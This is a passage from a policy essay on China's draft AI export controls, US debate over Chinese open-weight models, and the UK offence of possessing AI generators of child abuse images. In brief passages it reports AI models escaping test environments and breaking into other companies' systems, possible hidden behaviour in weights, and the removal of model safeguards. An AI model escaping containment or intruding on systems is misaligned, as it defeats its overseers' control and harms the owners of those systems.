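- It has 2 trillion parameters or more.
- It is at a "global leading" level, which a note in the draft defines as a place in the world's top ten.

A separate entry concerns training data. Chinese regulators class information as "important data" if a leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. A model trained on such data and offered as a service would need an export licence. The draft would ban exports of models trained on "core data", a more sensitive class.

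Reports differ on how the data entry relates to the three tests. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the restricted models as those trained on important data that also have at least 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking. Under that reading, a huge model trained only on ordinary web pages would not be restricted. Jincheng Tongda & Neal and Akin, which both go through the draft entry by entry, treat the data criterion as a separate reason to control a model. Their reading is much more likely to be right, because Jincheng Tongda & Neal note that the draft's exemptions for important data do not exempt a model from the other tests.

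There are two such exemptions. The first is for important data that anyone can lawfully obtain. The second applies if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of what the developer used and has not substantially improved core research and development ability in its field. The developer must also have taken the necessary security measures, and the model's answers must not reproduce the data. In a training set of 30 trillion tokens, 0.1% is 30 billion tokens, equivalent to several hundred thousand books. That limit is loose enough that the other conditions would probably decide most cases.

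This entry can require a licence even if the original data never leaves China. A developer that trained a model in Shanghai on restricted geological surveys and sold only the weights abroad would still need a licence if the surveys counted as important data and neither exemption applied.

### Size against compute

The parameter test and the compute test can give opposite answers for the same model. Take a model with 2 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion of them for each token and trains on 30 trillion tokens. The standard estimate of its training compute is:

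C ≈ 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24

That is 9% of the compute threshold, so the model does not meet that test. Its developer would have had to train it on about 333 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. But the model has exactly 2 trillion parameters, which meets the size test, so its developer would still need a licence.

The table compares it with three other invented models, all trained on the same 30 trillion tokens.

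| Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Training compute | Meets 10^26 test | Meets 2 trillion test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion | 50 billion | 9 × 10^24 | No | Yes |
| 1.9 trillion | 50 billion | 9 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 600 billion | 600 billion | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes | No |
| 2 trillion | 2 trillion | 3.6 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

Chinese developers mostly build models like those in the first two rows. American export controls have left them short of advanced chips, and such models take less computing to train. ChinaTalk reports estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs have taken about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. As of 20 October, no released Chinese model was known to have reached the threshold. Four had passed 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models.

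For now, the compute test would cover no models and the size test would cover a handful of leading ones. The size test will cover more later, since Alibaba announced in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters. The size test is weak because developers choose how many parameters their models have. The model in the second row has 5% fewer parameters than the one in the first and probably performs about as well, but neither numerical test would cover it.

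The top-ten test could cover such a model, but it is the vaguest of the three. The draft's note refers to evaluations by mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms in China and abroad, but does not name a ranking body. It lists overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety and training efficiency as possible measures. Rankings often differ, and a model in the top ten on a single narrow measure might need a licence. For example, a cheap and popular model of middling ability could qualify on usage alone.

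A company can work out a model's parameter count and compute before training starts, but not its place in a ranking. According to Akin, the ranking at the time of export is the one that counts. A developer could therefore sign a contract to deliver a model that needs no licence, but need one by the delivery date because a testing organisation has published new results. A model could also stop needing a licence as competitors overtake it.

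It is also unclear how officials would count operations and parameters. The commerce ministry stressed that most of the entries came with specific technical indicators, in answers to reporters published in full in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). It did not address distillation or explain whether the operations spent on fine-tuning count towards 10^26, or whether a company that adapts someone else's model must include the operations that went into the original. If officials counted only the parameters in use for each token, Kimi K3 would fall far below the size limit. ChinaTalk assumes that they would count all parameters, which is the natural reading.

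### Sending a model abroad and serving it from home

The Chinese commerce ministry told reporters that whether the controls apply depends mainly on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. In its view, a foreign customer who sends prompts to a Chinese model and reads the answers has not received the technology, so the developer needs no export licence. Lutnick's June order, by contrast, treated a foreigner's use of an American model as an export.

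| What the company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Offers it to foreign users through an API, app, website or online software | Outside the controls |
| Puts a lightweight version on a user's own device | Outside the controls |
| Installs it on its own cloud servers abroad | An export, but eligible for simplified licensing |
| Delivers the weights for a foreign customer to run | An export that needs a licence |

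Under the draft, a company that licenses its weights to a customer in Brazil has exported them, even if it keeps the intellectual property. So has a company that copies its weights to its own data centre in Frankfurt to give European users faster answers, even if no outsider has access to them. The ministry regards copying weights to a company's own overseas data centre as lower risk and offers simplified licensing for it, but has not exempted it. The position of companies that rent servers from a foreign cloud provider is less certain, because the ministry gave a company's own cloud as its example of a controllable risk.

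The exemption for devices does not quite fit the ministry's principle, since a model that runs on a phone in Jakarta has left China. The ministry was presumably thinking of small models cut down from larger ones. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn that officials haven't defined "lightweight" in detail and that a company should not rely on that label alone.

The draft does not restrict hosted access, so Chinese companies do not have to check users' nationality, the requirement that led Anthropic to shut down two models. Unrestricted access also leaves a gap, because a foreign competitor could distill a model through its API without anything the ministry would count as an export.

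### Open-weight releases

Many of China's leading developers publish their weights, so how the controls treat open-weight models matters more there than in the United States. The ministry distinguished technology that is already public from technology that a company is about to publish.

The controls would not cover anything already in the public domain, for example through an open-source release or an academic paper. Kimi K3 is well over the size limit, but its weights are already public, so anyone could still copy them across borders. The exclusion would not cover what Moonshot kept private. ChinaTalk points out that Chinese developers usually hold back their training data, data preparation methods and training code. Moonshot would need a licence to give K3's unpublished training code to a partner in Singapore.

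The ministry considers a new open-weight release an export of technology. It promises "automatic licensing" and similar conveniences for these releases, under which a company could in most cases export as soon as it had filed the paperwork. The same treatment would apply to joint research that uses foreign resources, having chips made abroad, and work on international technical standards. Akin notes that the ministries have not released all the details.

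The American rule of January 2025 let developers publish the weights of a model of any size without telling the government. The Chinese draft would require developers to file first. If licences are truly automatic, filing would be a small burden. But officials would learn of a model before its weights were public, when they could still stop its release. A ministry could hold back a particular model by deciding that it did not qualify for the automatic procedure.

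### Misuse or advantage

The ministry says the AI entries are meant to protect safety. It argues that tools that write and disguise malicious code could help someone attack critical infrastructure, the defence industry or core government systems, and that they could also threaten other countries if non-state groups had them. The government says it wants to keep AI under human control.

This explanation fits the entries on hacking. The ministries would ban the export of the most aggressive tools but only require a licence for tools that find security flaws, which defenders also need. A foreign attacker who cannot get the Chinese tool may find a similar one elsewhere, an objection that American encryption controls also faced.

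Concern about misuse explains the entry on large models less well. Parameter counts and rankings do not measure whether a model can hack into a power station. The ministry would also license open-weight releases almost automatically, even though their misuse would be hardest to stop. A government chiefly worried about strangers misusing large models would have been strictest about publication.

HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), a Hong Kong commentary that approves of the draft, offers another explanation. It describes the policy as a shift towards protecting the country's core assets, noting that China is at or near the front in most of the listed technologies. The solar entries support this view. The ministry justifies them by citing the growing use of solar technology in spacecraft and defence, but they include engineering for polysilicon plants that produce at least 30,000 tonnes a year,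 and it is hard to see how foreigners would misuse such a plant.

Two of the ministry's promises also suggest that the controls serve competition and diplomacy more than safety. The first is to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. An old model can be as useful to a criminal as when it was released, but it is worth less to a competitor. (BIS gave a safety reason for a similar exemption in 2025.) The second is to make exports easier for joint projects among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China has promoted. Membership is some indication of a country's relations with Beijing, but little indication of how well it would guard a dangerous model.

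ChinaTalk attributes the entries on large AI models, chip designs and computing clusters to the protection of intellectual property, and those on hacking tools and sensitive training data to state security. It places agents somewhere between the two. It also quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping said that protecting intellectual property bears on national security, so Chinese officials may not see these as separate motives.

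The draft allows open-weight releases, however, which suggests that Beijing is not simply trying to keep its best models at home. Free weights have won Chinese companies users and goodwill around the world. The draft seems designed to let that continue while stopping foreigners from acquiring the people, private methods and companies behind the models. Officials had a recent example in Manus, a company with Chinese roots that had developed an AI agent and moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, and the Chinese government later forced the two companies to undo the deal. A government can legitimately care about who owns a company, but that interest is commercial and strategic, and the danger of malicious code does not justify it.

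### The registration duty

The announcement imposed a registration requirement with immediate effect. Since 16 October, anyone exporting a technology on the draft list has had to register with the commerce ministry beforehand. The requirement lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force, and it covers exports that had begun but were not complete on 16 October. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision in which the ministries had paired a draft with such a requirement.

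A company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses the technology for use abroad, or lets a foreign party become the owner or controller of technology in China. The third case would cover a deal like the one for Manus, and ChinaTalk expects that moving a company's headquarters out of China would not avoid the requirement. The ministry can add other cases. Companies judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. The registration form covers the recipient, the end use, the technology's secrecy grade, and the circumstances of any export made without a contract. Such exports could include releasing a model's weights openly or sharing code within a corporate group.

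Registration informs the ministry but is not a licence, and some news coverage blurred the difference. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, announced that two leading developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had completed registration and the procedures for open-sourcing their models and authorising their use overseas. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) reported this as an approval. MiniMax made a narrower statement the next day, saying that it had completed the ministry's technology export registration for the open release and overseas licensing of some recent and forthcoming models, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. DeepSeek did not immediately reply to Reuters' questions, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval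 for AI global use*, so the claim about DeepSeek rests on Yuyuan Tantian's announcement.

None of DeepSeek's released models had more than 2 trillion parameters at the time. DeepSeek may have registered because of a top-ten ranking, because a larger model was on the way, or out of caution. Any of these reasons would mean the draft was affecting companies before its thresholds became law. The post presented the two registrations as proof that business could go on as usual, in contrast to what it called American technology blockades. Both registrations were quick, but the government was happy to see these models released, so they are weak evidence of how it would treat a model that worried it.

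The public consultation closed on 15 November, and no final catalogue appeared to have been published by early December. The three tests, the data criterion and the simplified licensing are still proposals, which the ministries can change. For now, a Chinese developer that wants to license a 2-trillion-parameter model to a foreign customer must register the export but does not need a licence under the new entries. According to ChinaTalk, this gives developers a reason to release their largest models quickly, because weights made public before the final rules would not be subject to them.

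## Chinese open-weight models in the United States

Neither Chinese nor American export law stops an American from downloading a Chinese open-weight model. China's draft would allow the export of most new releases after some paperwork, and the US rule of January 2025 never covered published weights. Two weeks after BIS published that rule, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed to ban imports of such models. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released the weights of R1, a cheap and capable model, and American technology shares had fallen sharply.

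### The Hawley bill

On 29 January 2025, Hawley introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). Starting 180 days after enactment, it would have banned imports of AI technology or intellectual property developed or produced in China, and exports of AI technology to China. It would also have forbidden Americans to do AI research or exchange research information with Chinese companies, universities or laboratories. Finally, it would have barred investment in Chinese AI companies that helped the Chinese military, assisted surveillance or took part in human rights abuses.

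The definitions were broad. "Artificial intelligence" covered any software that uses computation to make or aid decisions, and the listed technologies included hard drives and memory chips made to run such software. Read literally, the import ban could have applied to much of the Chinese hardware in an ordinary office.

Senator Josh Hawley's stated purpose was mainly economic. His office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* quotes him on "ensuring American economic superiority". It also calls DeepSeek a "data-harvesting" model. That complaint applies more to DeepSeek's own app, which sends users' questions to the company, than to a copy of the weights running on someone's own computer.

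### Whether downloading DeepSeek would have been a crime

TechInformed (2025) reported that the bill would prohibit Americans from downloading models such as R1, with up to 20 years in prison and fines of $1 million for individuals and $100 million for companies. The 20-year maximum comes from the Export Control Reform Act, whose penalties the bill applied to illegal imports. The $100 million fine was for violating the research ban, which carried no prison term.

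The bill left unclear whether downloading a model counted as importing it. It took its definitions of export and re-export from export law but did not define importation. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that an older trade law on imported "articles" did not cover files sent electronically. Hawley's bill listed software by name, however, and the Commerce Department could have settled the question in the regulations the bill required it to write. A download from a server in China would probably have counted as an import, but one from an American site such as Hugging Face, the main public library of open-weight models, is less clearly an import because the file was already in the country.

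People risked prison only if they broke the ban wilfully, which generally means knowing that the conduct is illegal. The civil fines had no such condition, so they could have applied to someone who downloaded R1 without knowing about the law.

The bill did not ban possession or use, so a student who already had R1 on a laptop when the import ban began could have kept running it. A classmate who downloaded the same file from China a day later would have risked prison, even though the two copies would have been equally dangerous.

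The research ban might also have covered downloading weights or a technical paper from DeepSeek, because it forbade Americans to transfer information relating to AI research directly from a Chinese company. An individual could have been fined up to $1 million and lost access to federal financial assistance for five years. The bill would also have made this offence an aggravated felony under immigration law, so a permanent resident convicted of it could have faced deportation.

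*The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* (Gupta and Reddie, 2025) argued that the bill risked stifling American innovation and weakening the technical lead it was meant to protect. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day Hawley introduced it, and PolicySoup's *S. 321 (119th) Bill Overview* still listed it there in mid-2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

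### How widely American companies use Chinese models

By 2026 a ban would have disrupted far more businesses. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reported that Alibaba's Qwen models had passed a billion downloads. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026) counted more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face that other developers had derived from Qwen.

Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that one of them handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost it at least $5,000 each to run. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5.

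Price explains much of the use of Chinese open-weight models in the United States. Uren notes in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (2026) that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones through an API. Airbnb also told congressional investigators that closed models offered it "limited flexibility", while it could adapt open-weight models as it liked.

Nobody knows how much Americans use Chinese open-weight models in total. In August 2026, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, accounted for 60% of the tokens that Americans requested through the marketplace OpenRouter. This figure excludes companies that run the weights on their own servers, so it may understate Chinese models' share of all use. It may instead overstate that share, because many large customers buy closed models directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

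### How far behind the models are

Evaluators usually measure the gap between Chinese and American models in months, based on when an American model first reached a similar level. In May 2026, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In July, it judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 comparable overall to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out about six months earlier.

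Other estimates are close to these. Britain's AI Security Institute found leading open-weight models four to seven months behind, depending on the ability measured, according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026). In testimony to Congress, Mahmood (2026) cited a calculation by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023. In December, Qian wrote in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year had consistently shown Chinese models behind.

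A model can lag the leading models overall and still come close to them in one dangerous ability. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, describes a September test by an American developer. The test found that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, the company behind GLM, could build complete cyber exploits by itself at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release.

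The committees' chairmen concluded that Americans could no longer assume a safe lead of six months in cybersecurity. The actual gap gave defenders about five months to prepare, which is not much less. The more important change is in who can use the ability. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners, whereas anyone can download Zhipu's weights and, by the committees' estimate, remove the safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing.

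CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, recommends judging the risk by what Chinese models can do and not just by how far they trail American ones. Capability is the better test for a rule meant to prevent harm, because a model that can hack a hospital's network is just as dangerous to the hospital when a stronger American model exists. The size of the lead matters more to a government worried about economic or military competition.

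### The measures officials considered

In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Other officials and members of Congress discussed milder measures. Few of these would directly restrict a person who runs a downloaded model at home.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Effect on a private person running the file | Position in early December 2026 |
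|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List designation | Suppliers of US-controlled items to the listed company | None | Applied to Zhipu, but officials held off on DeepSeek |
| Financial sanctions | Americans who deal with the sanctioned company | Uncertain | Threatened in July, with conflicting accounts of later action |
| Liability for hosts | Model libraries and cloud companies | Makes the file harder to find or run | A commentator's proposal |
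| Official warnings | Nobody | None | In use |
| Compulsory disclosure | Companies that use Chinese models | None | Under discussion |
| Ban in government systems | Federal agencies and, in wider versions, contractors | None outside government work | In force for DeepSeek in civilian agencies |
| Ban in critical infrastructure | Operators of sensitive systems | None | Recommended by the House committees |

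The Entity List names foreign companies and organisations that suppliers may not send US-controlled items to without a licence. BIS commonly reviews licence applications under a presumption of denial, and Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports this policy for the latest additions to the list. Listing a developer makes it harder for the company to buy American chips for its next model. But the listing does not apply to an American who downloads Zhipu's published weights, because the download sends nothing to the company.

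Officials have also been reluctant to list more model developers. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that a panel of several departments had approved listing DeepSeek, but the administration waited to avoid friction with Beijing. In November it listed a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba over the possible diversion of advanced chips. Alibaba denied any diversion, according to Bloomberg's *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*. The listing did not change the availability of the weights of Alibaba's Qwen models.

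Sanctions could reach further, because they can forbid Americans from dealing with a company at all. Contracting with a sanctioned developer for technical support would clearly violate them. It is unclear whether downloading the developer's free weights would too, and the exemption for "informational materials" might protect it. Someone who already had the weights and had no contact with the developer would have a stronger defence.

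Accounts differ on whether sanctions followed Bessent's threat. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry protesting in October against recent sanctions over alleged theft of trade secrets, without naming the targets. Reuters reported in November that American officials had not taken punitive action against Chinese AI companies.

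Hosts would be easier to regulate than individual users. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, points out that most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. Regulating hosts would most affect the largest models, because few people can run a model like Kimi K3 without renting a server. People could still run a small Qwen model on a laptop.

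Government warnings about Chinese models leave users to decide whether to use them. The State Department told American embassies to publicise the models' dangers, according to *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026). In September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on Chinese companies' use of distillation.

The disclosure plan would pressure companies without forbidding anything. Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models. One aim was to avoid new restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing. Airbnb's customers would learn from a notice where a model came from, but not that it runs on American servers or whether it is safe. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *Reported US plan to expose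 firms using Chinese AI slammed* objected that the plan would subject companies to political pressure over a commercial choice.

Congressional attention alone may have had a similar effect. Cursor told the House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. SpaceX, which bought Cursor in August, develops the Grok models, so it also had a commercial reason to switch.

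### Bans in government and the House report

Governments' strictest limits on Chinese models apply to their own systems. The Defense Department and some other agencies had already banned the models when, in October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products. That order probably covers only DeepSeek. China's commerce ministry described it as covering Chinese AI in general, but the American accounts mention only DeepSeek, and the House committees later asked the government to extend the restrictions to other developers.

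A ban on one developer does not cover other Chinese models. Reuters found in September that a government website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan proposal, would instead bar federal agencies from buying or operating models from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, according to PYMNTS.

The House committees published their report on 20 November, after a seven-month investigation. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives its title as "Beijing's AI Playbook". Its 12 recommendations are not law. According to Yeni Şafak's summary, the report recommends that the government prohibit Chinese models in federal systems and contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them. It also recommends that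 companies and agencies keep an "AI bill of materials", an inventory of the models and components inside their products.

These proposals would place few restrictions on private use. The committees also called for a national programme to develop American open-weight models, with public computing power and lawful access to leading American models for training. Uren considers this the report's best idea because American companies will keep choosing Chinese models until they have a good domestic alternative.

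A government can decide what software its employees use without telling citizens what to keep on their own computers. It can justify a similar rule for a power grid by the number of people who would suffer if the model failed. But neither reason would justify a rule for all federal contractors if it covered work with no connection to sensitive systems. For example, a caterer on a military base should not have to give up a menu-planning tool because it contains Qwen.

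### Where export controls can still act

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, which are stages that a company or user cannot easily avoid. Khawam advised the State Department on export controls and sanctions, according to Just Security.

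The argument makes most sense if it separates a model from the things needed to build or run it. US export controls do not stop someone in Ohio from downloading a Chinese model, because the model is entering the country rather than leaving it. The published exclusion would also cover the weights if they were sent abroad again. A government can still control things that are not public, such as advanced chips, and BIS's November rule on Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres takes that approach.

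Such controls can delay the next model, but they do not change the weights of Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2. Chinese developers have also been able to stay within several months of the frontier despite them. Preventing misuse of today's models therefore depends on hosts, domestic law or better defences.

### Misuse and dependence

The first argument for going further is that no company can interrupt some misuse of open-weight models. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House committees cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If the attacker ran the weights privately, DeepSeek could not have noticed suspicious requests or closed an account.

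MacCarthy describes a demonstration in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model without safeguards how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic. The model answered, but the demonstration did not show that the answer would have worked in a laboratory.

MacCarthy opposes banning open-weight models as a class but would ban any model, Chinese or American, that failed a safety assessment. The usual objection is that attackers would ignore the ban while honest companies obeyed it. MacCarthy answers that people say the same about gun laws, and that a banned model would become much harder to find and less attractive to ordinary users. This is a fair reply for casual misuse but a weaker one for a foreign intelligence service or an experienced criminal group, which could keep its own copy or rent servers abroad. MacCarthy accepts that American law cannot easily reach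 offshore companies and calls for cooperation with China.

War on the Rocks adds two dangers that arise even when the user is honest. Someone could tamper with a model before release, and services run from China could collect intelligence. A company that runs the weights in the United States largely avoids the intelligence risk, but tampering remains a danger because nobody can reliably find hidden behaviour by inspecting the weights. The House committees warn that ordinary evaluations may miss such behaviour, but Uren replies that this could be true of any AI system. DoorDash guards against the risk by treating everything a model produces as untrusted. The House report did not establish that any of the three companies' use of Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or a leak.

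The committees' other main argument is about dependence on Chinese models. They compare the models to Huawei and ZTE equipment, which small American telephone companies kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace the equipment. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, sees the same commercial strategy in AI, where Chinese companies give away weights and sell the services around them.

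The comparison understates an advantage of owning a copy. The Chinese government cannot switch off Airbnb's Qwen models, whereas a US order in June cut off foreign companies' access to Fable 5 in an evening. But a company that has built its products around Qwen depends on Alibaba for the next version, which Alibaba could charge for or keep private. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. That dependence is a reason to test alternatives early, but a weak reason to punish someone for using an old release.

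### How a restriction can displace risk

Controls on American models can displace risk if people respond by switching to something equally dangerous or harder to supervise. Graylin and Rosenwasser argued that the June order drove customers to America's competitors, and FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, thinks it also led more American companies to use Chinese models. FDD offers little evidence of how many switched because of the order, and they already had a strong reason to switch because Chinese models were cheaper.

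A ban on Chinese models could have a similar effect. If American hosts stopped offering Kimi K3, some customers would switch to a closed American model, whose developer might notice misuse. Others would use a foreign host or run a smaller model privately, and no American company could see what they were doing. The people most determined to misuse a model would have the strongest reason to use a foreign host or run a model privately.

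Companies could also hide or lose track of a model's origin. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks what a ban would mean for a Chinese model improved by an American start-up, or for a derivative hosted in Europe. Composer 2 is already an example of the first case. There are more than 100,000 Qwen derivatives, so a rule based on nationality would need to specify how much retraining makes a model American. If the rule were unclear, honest companies might stop using harmless derivatives, and less honest ones might rename them to avoid the ban.

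Defenders would lose tools as well. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with hosted frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it required real attack commands. The company instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware to examine more than 17,000 recorded events. The analysis took hours, when it would usually take days, and the company did not have to share its sensitive data.

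This is good evidence against a complete ban, though it does not show that only a Chinese model would have worked. American developers could give approved defenders a closed model with fewer safeguards, or release a comparable open-weight one. Meta, Nvidia and Reflection AI already publish open-weight models, but the House committees found that American developers had not matched the Chinese combination of price, performance and flexibility. Until they do, a ban would hurt researchers and small security teams more than it would hurt a large company with a contract for restricted access.

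### Who would gain from a ban

On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and other large companies defended open-weight models in a public letter. They argued that such models keep AI's gains from concentrating in a few hands and may be important to safety. Two days earlier the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies had warned that restrictions would "entrench incumbents". They cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products.

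The signatories have a commercial interest in keeping open-weight models available. Nvidia sells chips to people who run models themselves, Microsoft rents out servers, and start-ups want cheap models. Companies that sell closed models stand to gain from a ban, because it would remove their cheapest competitors. Uren cites a source close to the administration who told Axios that the leading laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months.

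Neither side's interest settles whether a particular model is dangerous. A ban based on tested abilities could at least be challenged with evidence, and it would apply equally to American models with the same abilities. A ban on all Chinese weights would protect American companies from competition even where a model was harmless. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that favouring closed models would also make it easier for a government to interfere with people's access to information. The June order lends some support to that concern, because the government had to deal with only one company to make Fable 5 unavailable.

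According to MacCarthy, however, the administration's voluntary review of advanced models apparently excludes open-weight ones, partly because of a campaign by Nvidia and a group representing small technology companies. MacCarthy considers the exclusion a mistake. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 escaped a test environment and altered another company's systems, and Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. A review before that release could still prevent harm because Meta still controls the weights.

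A Chinese developer has little reason to submit a model to an American review, so officials may see the weights only when everyone else does. CNAS recommends that the Commerce Department publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese release. The assessment would come too late to stop the first downloads, but it would give hospitals and banks early warning of what attackers could do with the model.

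## The UK offence of possessing an AI generator of child abuse images

Section 72 of the United Kingdom's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to possess an AI model made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images, even if the holder never uses it. The offence covers only this narrow class of models, but it goes further than Senator Hawley's bill, which would have punished Americans for downloading a Chinese model but not for keeping one they already had. Parliament passed the act in April 2026, but section 72 had not taken effect by late July, and no start date was known by early December.

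British law already prohibited making, possessing or distributing abuse images, including those produced by AI. But police who found a model adapted to produce such images, but no images, could not charge its owner with possessing the model. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* (2026) reports that offenders adapt ordinary image models to produce abuse imagery, sometimes of a particular child, and sell the adapted models to others for significant profits.

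### The elements of the offence

Section 72 adds sections 46A to 46C to the Sexual Offences Act 2003, for England and Wales. Under these sections, it is an offence to make or adapt a thing "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of ...", or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. The act calls it a CSA image-generator.

A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service. This wording avoids the dispute in American export law over whether a model is technology or software. A file of weights is information in electronic form, and a website that runs the model for paying customers is a service. It is less clear whether those customers possess anything, since they never receive a copy. Prosecutors would probably charge them over the images instead.

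The definition of a CSA image relies on two older categories. The first is an indecent photograph or "pseudo-photograph" of a child, meaning an image that appears to be a photograph, however it was made. The second is a "prohibited image", which covers certain pornographic drawings, cartoons and other pictures that do not look like photographs. In Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, the criminal lawyer Daniel Jackson points out that AI images increasingly fall between the two, so it may be unclear which offence applies. This uncertainty matters less for generators in England and Wales, where images in either category count as CSA images.

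A minister told the House of Lords in November 2025 that the government wanted a unified approach across the country, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). The act creates corresponding offences for Scotland and Northern Ireland, but the Scottish version leaves out prohibited images. A model adapted to draw only cartoons of abuse could therefore be illegal to possess in England but legal in Scotland.

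The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Anyone sentenced to at least 12 months in England and Wales also becomes subject to the rules for registered sex offenders. The offence applies to British nationals and British companies that do any of these things abroad. Parliament excluded this offence from the statutory defence for victims of modern slavery who were compelled to commit a crime.

### What "made or adapted for use" covers

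The offence under section 46A depends on the purpose for which someone made or adapted the model. The ability to produce abuse images is not enough, because many general image models could produce them if a user got past the safeguards, and a test of capability would have criminalised people who use those models lawfully.

The 1953 law on carrying offensive weapons in public uses the same phrase. It covers articles made to cause injury, such as a knuckleduster, and articles adapted to cause it, such as a bottle broken on purpose. It also covers an ordinary article, such as a kitchen knife, if the carrier intends to hurt someone with it. Section 46A does not extend to ordinary tools in this way, so a person who keeps an unaltered general image model does not commit this offence, even while planning to make abuse images with it, although producing a single image would be a crime under the older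 law against making such images.

By contrast, someone who holds a version that a stranger adapted for abuse imagery can be prosecuted. The prosecution must prove that the person possessed the file and that somebody adapted it for that purpose. It does not have to prove that the holder adapted it, produced any images or meant to do either, so someone who keeps the file out of curiosity is as exposed to prosecution as someone who plans to use it.

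Section 46A is unclear about cases between these. Suppose a hobbyist alters a model so that it no longer refuses any request. It can now produce abuse images, along with everything else it used to refuse. On a narrow reading, the hobbyist did not adapt it "for" abuse images, because producing them was not the aim. On a broader reading, it is enough if producing them was one aim among several, and a jury could infer that from how the hobbyist described the model to others.

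Parliament gave courts more guidance in section 99 of the same act, which deals with "nudification tools" that make fake intimate images of real people.

| | Abuse image generators (section 72) | Intimate image generators (section 99) |
|---|---|---|
| Acts covered | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying, offering to supply | Making, adapting, supplying, offering to supply |
| How to judge the purpose | No guidance beyond "made or adapted for use" | What a reasonable person would consider it to be, in all the circumstances |
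| Defence for a careful developer | None specific | The developer took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent |
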